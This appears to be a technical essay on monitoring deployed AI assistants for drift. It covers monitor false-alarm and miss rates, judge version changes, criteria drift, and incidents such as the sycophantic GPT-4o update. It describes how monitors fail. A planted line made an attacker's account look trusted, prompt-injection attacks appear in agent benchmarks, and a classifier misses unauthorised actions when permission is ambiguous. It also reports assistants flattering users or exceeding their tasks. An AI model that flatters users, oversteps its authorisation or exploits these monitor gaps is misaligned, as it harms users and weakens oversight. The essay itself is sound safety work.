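The two errors in the "drifting" column are not equally harmful. Suppose the retail assistant emails account data to a customer's former partner and the monitor assigns "drifting". Somebody may read the conversation next week, but until then the assistant keeps running and may disclose more data. If the monitor instead assigns "drifting" to an ordinary email to the account holder, a reviewer loses a few minutes. A combined error rate is therefore of little use. If responding late to a disclosure is as bad as spending the time on 1,000 reviews, reviewing is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 1,000 is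 right.

Nobody can fill in the middle row before choosing a definition of drifting. In situation D, where the assistant has started writing to couriers and household members, a report of "drifting" is correct on the baseline view but causes an unnecessary review under explicit rules. Each definition also needs its own evidence of the true state. For "not yet decided", an auditor checks whether the trace really leaves the criterion open. For a change from the baseline, somebody has to know whether the system changed, which is easiest when an engineer changed it on purpose. Checking a forecast of 28% takes a group of runs, and checking a departure from purpose takes someone who knows what the customer wanted. An assistant can also have both changed from its baseline and broken a criterion, so the company has to decide which label takes precedence.

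Most published tests avoid these problems by requiring only a yes/no alarm from the monitor. They therefore give error rates for the four corners of the table but none for the middle row or column.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 outputs, of which 1% violate a criterion. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
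|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (15%) are correct. The monitor assigns the correct state to 95% of all outputs, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would do so for 99%.

The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that an alarm is right equal the odds of a violation before the alarm, multiplied by the ratio of the catch rate to the false positive rate:

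(1/99) × (0.90/0.05) = 18/99

Odds of 18 to 99 are a probability of 15%. For half of the alarms to be right at this base rate, the ratio would have to be 99 instead of 18, for example with a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. When violations are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is right. If one output in 10,000 discloses account data, the same monitor raises about 500 false alarms for each disclosure, and 0.2% of its alarms are right.

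### Recovering the true rate

The monitor in the example flags 5.85% of outputs, nearly six times the true violation rate. If the company knows both error rates, it can correct for this. Let π be the true rate, s the catch rate, f the false positive rate and q the share of outputs flagged. Then

q = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f)/(s − f)

With the numbers above, π = (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. The correction gives only the rate, so a person still has to read the flagged outputs to find out which are violations.

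A soft criterion needs this correction because the limit applies to the true rate. Suppose the assistant fails to name the next step for eight of 200 customers, which the limit of ten allows. A judge with these error rates would flag about 17 conversations on average (7.2 real failures and 9.6 false ones), and the monitor would report "violated". Even a flawless assistant would receive ten flags a week. If the counts of four and eight in situation B came from such a judge, the formula would return a negative failure rate, so either the counts were low by chance or the assumed error rates are wrong for this traffic.

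The judge's errors also hide drift. If the true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the share of flagged conversations rises by only a quarter, from 6.7% to 8.4%.

The correction is sensitive to the false positive rate. If f were 4% instead of 5%, the same 5.85% of flagged outputs would imply a true rate of 2.2% instead of 1%. A company can measure f fairly easily because compliant outputs are plentiful, but the catch rate is harder to measure. To establish a catch rate of 90% to within 5 points, the company would need about 138 known violations. At a base rate of 1%, it would have to label about 13,800 randomly chosen outputs to find that many. Planting artificial violations takes less work, but they may be easier to catch than real ones.

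### Measured error rates

Recent evaluations report both kinds of error for four quite different tasks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a formal monitor with five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tested C-Trace, which checks an agent against four principles of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR: getting consent, using data only for declared purposes, collecting no more than necessary, and erasing data on request.

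In AgentMonBench, the benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, a language model judges whether a coding agent made a consequential decision that the user should have a chance to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a related monitor in its "auto mode", a classifier that blocks risky actions the user did not authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often the classifier is wrong.

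| Test | Source of the labels | Violating and harmless cases | Violating cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, AgentDojo | Benchmark's own check of whether the attack succeeded | 1,931 and 123 | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Five general rules, R-Judge | Benchmark's safety labels | 301 and 270 | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| C-Trace with 10% noise | Fixed procedure that reads the trace and the policy | 1,033 and 200 | 88% to 100% | 0% to 16% |
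| AgentMonBench, three subsets | Planted gaps and changes, or users' later objections, with human review | 50 and 50 in each subset | 46% to 94% | 12% to 88% |
| Auto mode classifier | Employees who denied an action or flagged it later | 52 and 10,000 | 83% | 0.4% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because each test defines violations and harmless cases differently. The share of violating cases also depends on how each test was built, ranging from about 0.5% in the auto mode test to 94% in the AgentDojo comparison, so the table does not show how often an alarm would be right in actual use. For example, the model GLM-5.3 caught 54% of the relevant cases in one AgentMonBench subset and flagged 16% of the others. With that accuracy, 77% of alarms are right at the benchmark's base rate of 50%, but only about 3% would be right at a base rate of 1%.

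Small samples add uncertainty. The 16% in that example is eight cases out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 29%. Kekatos and colleagues give an interval from 22% to 38% for their 29.3%, and *SafetyDrift*'s false positive rate is based on even fewer safe traces.

### Where the errors come from

Some monitors raise false alarms because their rules also match legitimate work. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent works alone after that, so the user cannot approve anything. The rule "no payment without an approval" therefore flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. On the travel tasks, where agents seldom move money or send data, the rules flagged 16.5% and 11.1%, respectively. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules like these can select runs for human review but should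 not block actions by themselves.

Flagging a transfer only if the account had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the agent's earlier records worked better than flagging every payment. It lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0% but cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of 25 harmless banking runs. However, an attacker could plant a line that made the criminal's account look familiar, and one such line hid 94% of the transfers that the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then trusted an account only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made, which defeated this attack without changing the other rates. Error rates measured without an attacker would not have shown any difference between the two versions.

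The choice of rules matters as much as the method. On the R-Judge records, the five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe cases, while ContrAgent's contracts caught 87%.

C-Trace can make mistakes even when its rules are right, because it must first extract the kinds of personal data in each message or tool call. With perfect extraction, it missed no violations and raised no false alarms, but Kahani and colleagues point out that this result checks the logic of the rules and does not predict performance in service. When they randomly deleted 10% of the extracted data categories, C-Trace missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the rule and the agent. When they added false categories at the same rate, it flagged up to 16% of harmless conversations. At 50% noise, these maximums rose to 60% and 54%. C-Trace missed no violations of the rule about declared purposes at any noise level, because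 the noise did not affect the purpose label.

The noise levels are assumptions, so a company would have to measure how often its own extraction fails. The labels are uncertain too. A separate language model, given only the text of the GDPR, agreed with 88% of 251 violations that the fixed procedure identified, but with only 71% of those about consent. If two reasonable readings of a rule differ this often, a 12% error rate may partly reflect which reading the company chose.

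A monitor can also have all the evidence and still judge it wrongly. One subset of AgentMonBench uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor reads each session up to the objection. GPT-5.6 Luna, given the evidence as a graph of related actions, flagged 94% of these sessions but also 84% of the sessions without such a decision. In a related test on the same kind of session, the models had to name the decision. Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each failed on more than half of the 100 sessions. In every failure the input included the relevant records, so a verdict of "not yet decided" would not have helped.

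Similarly, in most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A judge could make the same mistake in situation D by taking "please sort out my delivery" as permission for the retail assistant to write to the customer's household.

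### One classifier, many miss rates

Later tests of auto mode show that an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two of these tests, a study with planted commands and a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by other researchers, who placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other to make the user's permission ambiguous.

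| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its task | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous situations | 81% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but differences between the cases probably explain most of the spread. The invented attempts to send data outside were easier to catch than the real cases, so a company that measures its catch rate with planted violations may overestimate it. The classifier missed nine of the 52 real cases, but with so small a sample the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

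In the stress test, the false positive rate was 19.8%, compared with 0.4% on employees' ordinary tool calls. The 81% miss rate is partly due to auto mode letting some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, run without a classifier check. Among the actions that should reach the classifier, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The stress test was designed to find the classifier's weak points, so the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. But a company whose customers often give vague instructions should expect a rate between the two.

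### Capping false alarms

The number of false alarms the company can accept depends on how many outputs it can review, so it may prefer to set that number in advance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple way to do this. A summary of the paper, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, calls the method CRC Monitor, for "conformal risk control". A separate model, the verifier, gives the output a safety score s_t after each step t. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. A higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also causes more false alarms.

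To set λ, the company collects n safe conversations, labels them, and counts how many of them each possible threshold would flag. If R̂(λ) is that share and ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, it chooses the largest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The added term allows for the chance that the sample makes the threshold look better than it is. With 200 safe conversations and a cap of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them, because (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5%. With fewer than 19 safe conversations, no threshold can meet a 5% cap.

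The guarantee limits the false alarm rate to at most ε on average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn, so one unlucky sample can still produce a threshold with a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version, which keeps the rate below ε for all but a small share δ of possible samples, but it needs more data or catches fewer violations. Both versions count a safe conversation as a false alarm if its score falls below λ at any step, so both guarantees still hold when the monitor checks after every step.

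Such a cap limits the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags, not the share of alarms that are wrong. In one experiment, the monitor had a cap of 20% and checked two models' solutions to math problems. Mistral-7B got 74% of the problems wrong, and the monitor caught about 80% of its wrong solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% wrong, and the monitor caught about 75% of those. If the monitor flagged 20% of the correct solutions in both cases, about 92% of the alarms for Mistral were right, but only about 29% of those for Haiku.

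A limit on false alarms also doesn't determine how many harmful outputs the monitor catches. With the same limit of 20%, the monitor caught almost all harmful outputs in a dataset for which its verifier had special training, but only 32% of the harmful conversations in another. A more complex method, which uses the whole history of scores, caught 54% of the harmful conversations in the second dataset, but later in the conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a score can rank cases well overall and still give few useful first alerts at a low false alarm rate. A company that worries more about misses can limit those instead by choosing the smallest threshold that meets the limit, but it must then accept the resulting number of false alarms, because with one verifier, a single threshold determines both rates.

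Both guarantees assume that the calibration data and the future data come from the same distribution. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states that a shift in the data voids guarantees of this type. This is a problem for a drift monitor because the cap may fail just when the assistant drifts.

The cap on false alarms still holds if violations become more frequent while the safe outputs stay the same, because it depends only on the scores of safe outputs. In situation A, however, the safe outputs change. If the verifier gives lower scores to jokes and exclamation marks, the monitor may flag far more than 5% of harmless conversations. A rise in alarms can therefore come from more violations or from different safe replies, and the company has to label a new sample to find out which.

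### What a middle state does to the errors

A monitor can create a middle state by using two thresholds, reporting "violated" only for very low scores and "drifting" for moderately low ones. Suppose the company does this with the 10,000 outputs from the earlier example and sets the upper threshold generously to catch more violations:

| | Reported "violated" | Reported "drifting" | Reported "aligned" |
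|---|---|---|---|
| 100 violating outputs | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| 9,900 compliant outputs | 50 | 940 | 8,910 |

Now 55% of the entries on the "violated" list are correct, up from 15%, so the company can reasonably stop the assistant when an entry appears there. The monitor also misses five violations instead of ten. But the number of outputs to review has risen from 585 to 1,085, and 35 real violations are on a "drifting" list where more than 96% of the entries are harmless. The benefit depends on whether reviewers still read that list carefully.

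No study appears to have measured how people respond to a "drifting" label or to drift alarms from a language-model monitor. The closest evidence concerns the permission prompts in Claude Code, which ask users to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

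These results fit the idea that people stop looking when nearly every request is harmless, but the company that reported them was justifying its decision to replace the prompts. The testers worked on projects that were not their own, so they had less to lose than a real user. They were also trying to finish a coding task, whereas a reviewer of drift alarms is only reviewing. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline within sessions, because the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not approve everything automatically. If reviewers nevertheless caught violations at the testers' overall rate, they would find about five of the 35 on the "drifting" list.

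The company could have another model review the uncertain cases before a person does. Auto mode already works this way. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate on real cases from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would be right, compared with 17% of the alarms that remain after the second stage.

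Making false alarms less disruptive also helps. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Similarly, in situation C, a false alarm from checking the recipient before the email goes out would delay the email only briefly and take none of a reviewer's time.

For alarms that need human review, the company can measure its reviewers' attention by adding a few conversations with known violations to the "drifting" list. If the reviewers approve most of these conversations, a longer list will not make customers safer.

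## When the criteria, the judge or the inputs change

A monitor's error rates apply only to the judge, criteria and traffic they were measured with. If any of these changes, the monitor can report "drifting" even though the model has not changed. Whether that report is wrong depends on what "drifting" is meant to describe.

On a narrow definition, only the model can drift. If it does, the company knows to contact the supplier, which can explain a change in the model or restore the previous version. On a broad definition, the assistant is drifting whenever the gap between its outputs and what the company wants is widening, whatever the cause. A customer who gets a worse answer has the same problem whether the cause is the model or a faulty server. But the gap also widens when the company raises its standards, so on the broad definition an assistant can drift even if its outputs stay the same.

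A reported change can come from the model, the inputs, the criteria, the judge or the serving software, which passes requests to the model, chooses its settings and returns its replies. A change in the criteria or the judge alters only the verdicts on the outputs, while a change in any of the others alters the outputs themselves.

### Harder questions

Suppose the retail assistant fails to name the next step in 1% of conversations on easy topics, such as delivery dates, and in 8% on hard ones, such as returns from abroad. In an ordinary week 10% of conversations concern hard topics, so the overall failure rate is

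0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%

Then new customs rules come into force, and hard topics rise to 40% of conversations:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%

The failure rate has more than doubled, although the assistant handles each topic as well as before. In machine-learning terms, this is data drift, not concept drift. In a sample of 200 customers, the two rates would produce an average of 3.4 and 7.6 failures, close to the four and eight in situation B. A harder mix of questions could therefore explain that rise without any change in the model.

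A change in the mix can also hide a decline. If hard topics fell from 40% back to 10% while both failure rates doubled, to 2% on the other topics and 16% on the hard ones, the overall failure rate would drop from 3.8% to 3.4%, and the dashboard would show an improvement.

The company can avoid both errors by comparing failure rates within each topic, or by applying the old mix of topics to the new rates. The drawback is that each topic has fewer conversations. In the example, the sample contains 20 conversations on hard topics in the ordinary week and 80 in the later one. For two rates of 8%, the standard error of the difference is

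√[0.08 × 0.92 × (1/20 + 1/80)] ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 points, so the failure rate on hard topics would have to rise by about 13 points to be significant. Pooling the topics has its own cost when only one of them gets worse. Li simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately could do so with the same number of calls to the expensive judge.

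### A different judge

In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 1% violated a criterion, and the judge caught 90% of the violations and flagged 5% of the compliant outputs. If an update raises the false positive rate to 6%, the number of flags rises from 585 to 684. A company that doesn't know about the update will still correct the result with the old error rates:

(0.0684 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.022

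The estimated violation rate rises from 1% to 2.2% because the correction treats all 99 extra flags as evidence of violations. A constant bias in the judge cancels when a company compares two periods, as Kaplan argues, but updating the judge makes the bias different in each period.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, isolated this effect by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

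s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) contains the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and w contains their weights. The offset b represents general severity, and g converts the result into a score. Zhang and Yang cannot observe these quantities directly, but each kind of change leaves a different pattern in the scores:

| Change | Clearest example | Pattern | Response |
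|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (b) | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations | Convert between the two scales |
| Weights (w) | Gemma 3 to 4 | Weak proposals scored lower and strong ones higher | Score old items again |
| Scale (g) | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals in the larger pool got the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, and they show that an average can hide the main problem. The new Mistral version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read a few of them would have had no reason to suspect that the scores were useless. Its scores did not collapse on a set of code reviews, so a company has to test a new judge on its own kind of output.

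Converting the scores only partly fixes the problem, even when the main change is in how strict the judge is. For both Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two versions put 33% of the proposals on different sides of a cut-off. Conversion reduced this to 19%, but with a yes/no criterion the two versions would still give different verdicts on those proposals.

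In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) collected scores for 2,377 student essays from 12 LLM judges and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Severity changed in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched between the two versions that differed most could have seen scores drop by that much even though its students wrote as well as before. Calibrating each judge against essays marked by people removed this false decline almost completely.

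The usual check, correlating a judge's scores with human scores, would not have revealed the problem, because all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 even though the strictest and the most lenient were 219 points apart. Sunkavalli accessed every judge through one company's platform, so some of the differences between versions may come from the serving software.

A new version of the judge may not be more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the accuracy of successive releases of the MiniMax judge differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. A company that upgrades may therefore lose the ability to compare new scores with old ones without gaining accuracy. Checks in ordinary code don't have this problem. In situation C, a program that compares the email's recipient with the account holder gives the same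 answer whichever judge the company uses.

### Criteria that change during grading

People also change their minds about what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs, and selects automatic tests that agree with the grades. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was asked to extract well-known names from 100 tweets.

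The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Five of them wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad.

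Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced, so a new model or prompt could lead to new criteria. They compare this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. The study shows that even experienced developers cannot write down everything they want before they see outputs. It can't show how long the criteria would keep changing, since each participant had at most 40 minutes and none deployed the tests.

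Situation D follows this pattern. After the company sees the messages to couriers and household members and writes a criterion about recipients, the monitor will report violations in conversations it previously passed.

Any comparison over time has to use one version of the criteria. Suppose a manager decides that the next step must include a date. In this week's sample, eight customers heard no next step and another 12 heard one without a date, so the new criterion raises the failure rate from 4% to 10%. To find out whether the assistant has changed, the company has to apply the new criterion to the baseline sample too.

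Loosening a criterion is riskier because it makes the failure rate fall. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to match what the model can do. The monitor's figures look the same in both cases, so the company needs a record of who changed the criterion and why.

Later tools are designed to find criteria sooner. *RubricCraft* (2026) derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task, without a person's grades. Attune, the tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), looks for criteria that outputs with the same score share and that distinguish them from outputs with other scores. Methods based on differences may miss anything all the outputs share. If the assistant had written to couriers in every attempt, comparing the attempts would not reveal that recipients were an issue.

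Revising a criterion also may not change the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations and left the replies unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from bad rewrites. A company that edits a criterion should still keep a few outputs whose verdicts ought to change and check that they do.

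### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it.

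Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not made that criterion part of its release process, and no release test measured it.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the first statement, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn approval would tend to do well on such tests, so they were poorly suited to catching this fault.

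On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. For a short time, the outputs were therefore better even though the model still had the weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the faulty update.

### Anthropic's postmortems of 2025 and 2026

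In two other episodes users noticed a decline that had nothing to do with the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 to three faults in the serving software:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- A faulty setting occasionally inserted unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
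- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the company's chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

The routing error began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic reports that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation and that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

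The misrouting would also be hard to detect by sampling. Suppose an assistant normally fails a criterion 2% of the time and a misrouted one fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.06% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted and 3.3% when 16% are. In samples of 200, that is an average rise from about four failures to between six and seven, which looks like chance. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had many bad replies. Grouping failures by user or by server would have made the pattern easier to see.

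The second episode concerned Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) dates the changes to March and April 2026 and notes that they did not affect the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

| Change | Purpose | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
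| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 26 March to 10 April |
| A limit on the length of replies | Less verbose answers | Worse coding | 16 to 20 April |

Internal tests again missed the problem at first. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing before the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company had deliberately reduced reasoning after some users complained about long waits. Other users then objected to the lower quality, so the two groups would have disagreed about whether the change moved Claude away from what they wanted.

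### What each definition would have reported

Neither company has published results from monitors of the kinds compared here, so the following table is inference from their accounts:

| Meaning of "drifting" | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet decided | "Aligned", because no test covered sycophancy | "Violated" for stray Thai text if a rule covered language, otherwise "aligned" | "Aligned", unless a rule covered the lost quality |
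| Changed from a baseline | "Drifting" if the monitor measured flattery or agreement | "Aligned" at 0.8% of requests, perhaps "drifting" at 16% | "Drifting" if it measured the amount of reasoning |
| Violation likely | "Aligned", because no past runs had sycophancy marked as a violation | "Aligned", because the faults gave little warning within a conversation | Perhaps "drifting" in sessions where the deletions accumulated |
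| Moving away from what was asked | "Drifting" by the Model Spec, perhaps "aligned" by users' reactions | Mostly "aligned", because a poor reply still addressed the request | "Drifting" in sessions where Claude lost track of its work |

No definition catches all three episodes unless someone chose the right feature or rule beforehand. A baseline monitor does best, but it would also have flagged many harmless updates.

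Under the narrow definition, in which "drifting" describes only the model, the label fits GPT-4o but neither of the Claude episodes. An operator who relied on that definition would have dismissed justified complaints. The broad definition is therefore better for raising an alarm, provided that the company holds the criteria fixed during the comparison. The cause belongs in a separate entry, to be filled in after an investigation.

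### Finding the part that moved

An investigation can change one part at a time and hold the others still. For this, the company has to keep a sample of old outputs, a fixed set of questions and a frozen copy of the judge with its criteria. It can then run three comparisons:

| Part that changed | Old outputs, current judge and criteria | New answers to the fixed questions, frozen judge and criteria | Live outputs, frozen judge and criteria |
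|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or criteria | Verdicts change | Same | Same |
| Inputs | Same | Same | Failure rate changes |
| Model or serving software | Same | Failure rate changes | Failure rate usually changes |

"Same" here means within ordinary variation. If the judge or the criteria seem responsible, running the new judge with the old criteria shows which one made the difference. If the inputs seem responsible, failure rates within each topic should have stayed about the same.

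Judging old outputs again takes the least work of any check, and it is sensitive because both judges see the same items. Detecting the rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 6% with 80% power would require about 8,100 compliant outputs in each of two separate samples. If the company instead gives 1,000 old compliant outputs to both versions of the judge, and the new version flags the same 50 as the old one plus ten more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A judge that often changes its own verdicts would make this result harder to interpret, so the company should also run the old version twice.

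A small fixed set can help. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes in severity, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

Li made this check continuous. While the monitor runs, the current judge regularly scores "anchors", old outputs that people have already labelled. A decline in the assistant cannot affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. If scores on the anchors and the live outputs both trigger alarms within a set interval, the monitor attributes the alarms to the judge.

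The method needs enough anchors. When Li's monitor had 200 anchors and scored one for every five live items, it identified a switch to a stricter scoring prompt in 91 of 120 simulated runs, and in 110 when it allowed a longer interval between the two alarms. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed, because the altered scores of live outputs raised an alarm before the anchors supplied enough evidence. The rule also reports only "judge" when both the judge and the assistant have changed, so the company has to check the assistant again after recalibrating the judge.

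Freezing the judge is easy with an open model that runs on the company's own computers. With a rented model, the company can request a dated version, but Zhang and Yang caution that this does not guarantee unchanged weights. The supplier can also withdraw the version, as happened to one of Sunkavalli's judges during the study. The company should therefore have the old and new judges score the same outputs before it switches, while both are available.

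The fixed questions have to be sent the same way as customers' questions. In the 2026 episode, questions sent directly to Anthropic's API would have shown no decline, because the faults were in Claude Code and related products. A decline in Claude Code but not in the API would have shown that the model was not the cause. But single questions sent through Claude Code would not have revealed the deletion bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. For the serving faults of 2025, an outside customer could have shown that the outputs had changed, but not whether the cause was new weights or faulty servers.

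### When to reset the baseline

Once the company has found the cause and approved a change, it has to decide whether the new outputs should become the baseline. If it never resets the baseline, the monitor keeps flagging every approved improvement, and staff learn to ignore the label.

If the company resets the baseline after every approved change, a slow decline can pass unnoticed. Suppose each monthly update raises the failure rate by half a point, from 2% to 5% after six updates, and the company samples 800 customers a month. Each monthly rise is smaller than its standard error of 0.7 to 1.1 points, so every update looks harmless. The total rise of 3 points is significant, at 3.3 standard errors, but only a comparison with the original sample would reveal it. By then the assistant has reached the limit of its soft criterion. Monitors that adjust their own thresholds can miss a slow decline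 in the same way, without anyone having approved the change.

The GPT-4o update shows that a single reset can hide a fault. OpenAI approved the update based on its tests. A monitor that reset its baseline at that approval would have treated sycophantic replies as normal from the first day.

Keeping two baselines avoids most of the problem. Comparing new outputs with the latest approved sample shows unexpected changes since the last update, and comparing them with the original sample shows how far the assistant has moved in total. For a failure rate, the comparison with the original should raise an alarm only when the rate rises. The current judge has to score both baseline samples under the current criteria, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from a change in the judge or criteria rather than in the outputs.

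The original sample also becomes outdated as customers stop asking about discontinued products, and old human labels may no longer reflect what the company wants. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time but leaves open how to decide when. The company could replace part of the sample at a time and score the old and new parts together, so that it can still link results from before and after the replacement.

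When a change is neither clearly better nor clearly worse, a person has to judge the total change since the original sample. In situation D, the company might approve messages to couriers, then to household members, then to neighbours who accept parcels. Each step looks small next to the one before. When the manager compares the latest recipients with those in the original sample, the question becomes whether the company would have allowed all of these messages when it first released the assistant.
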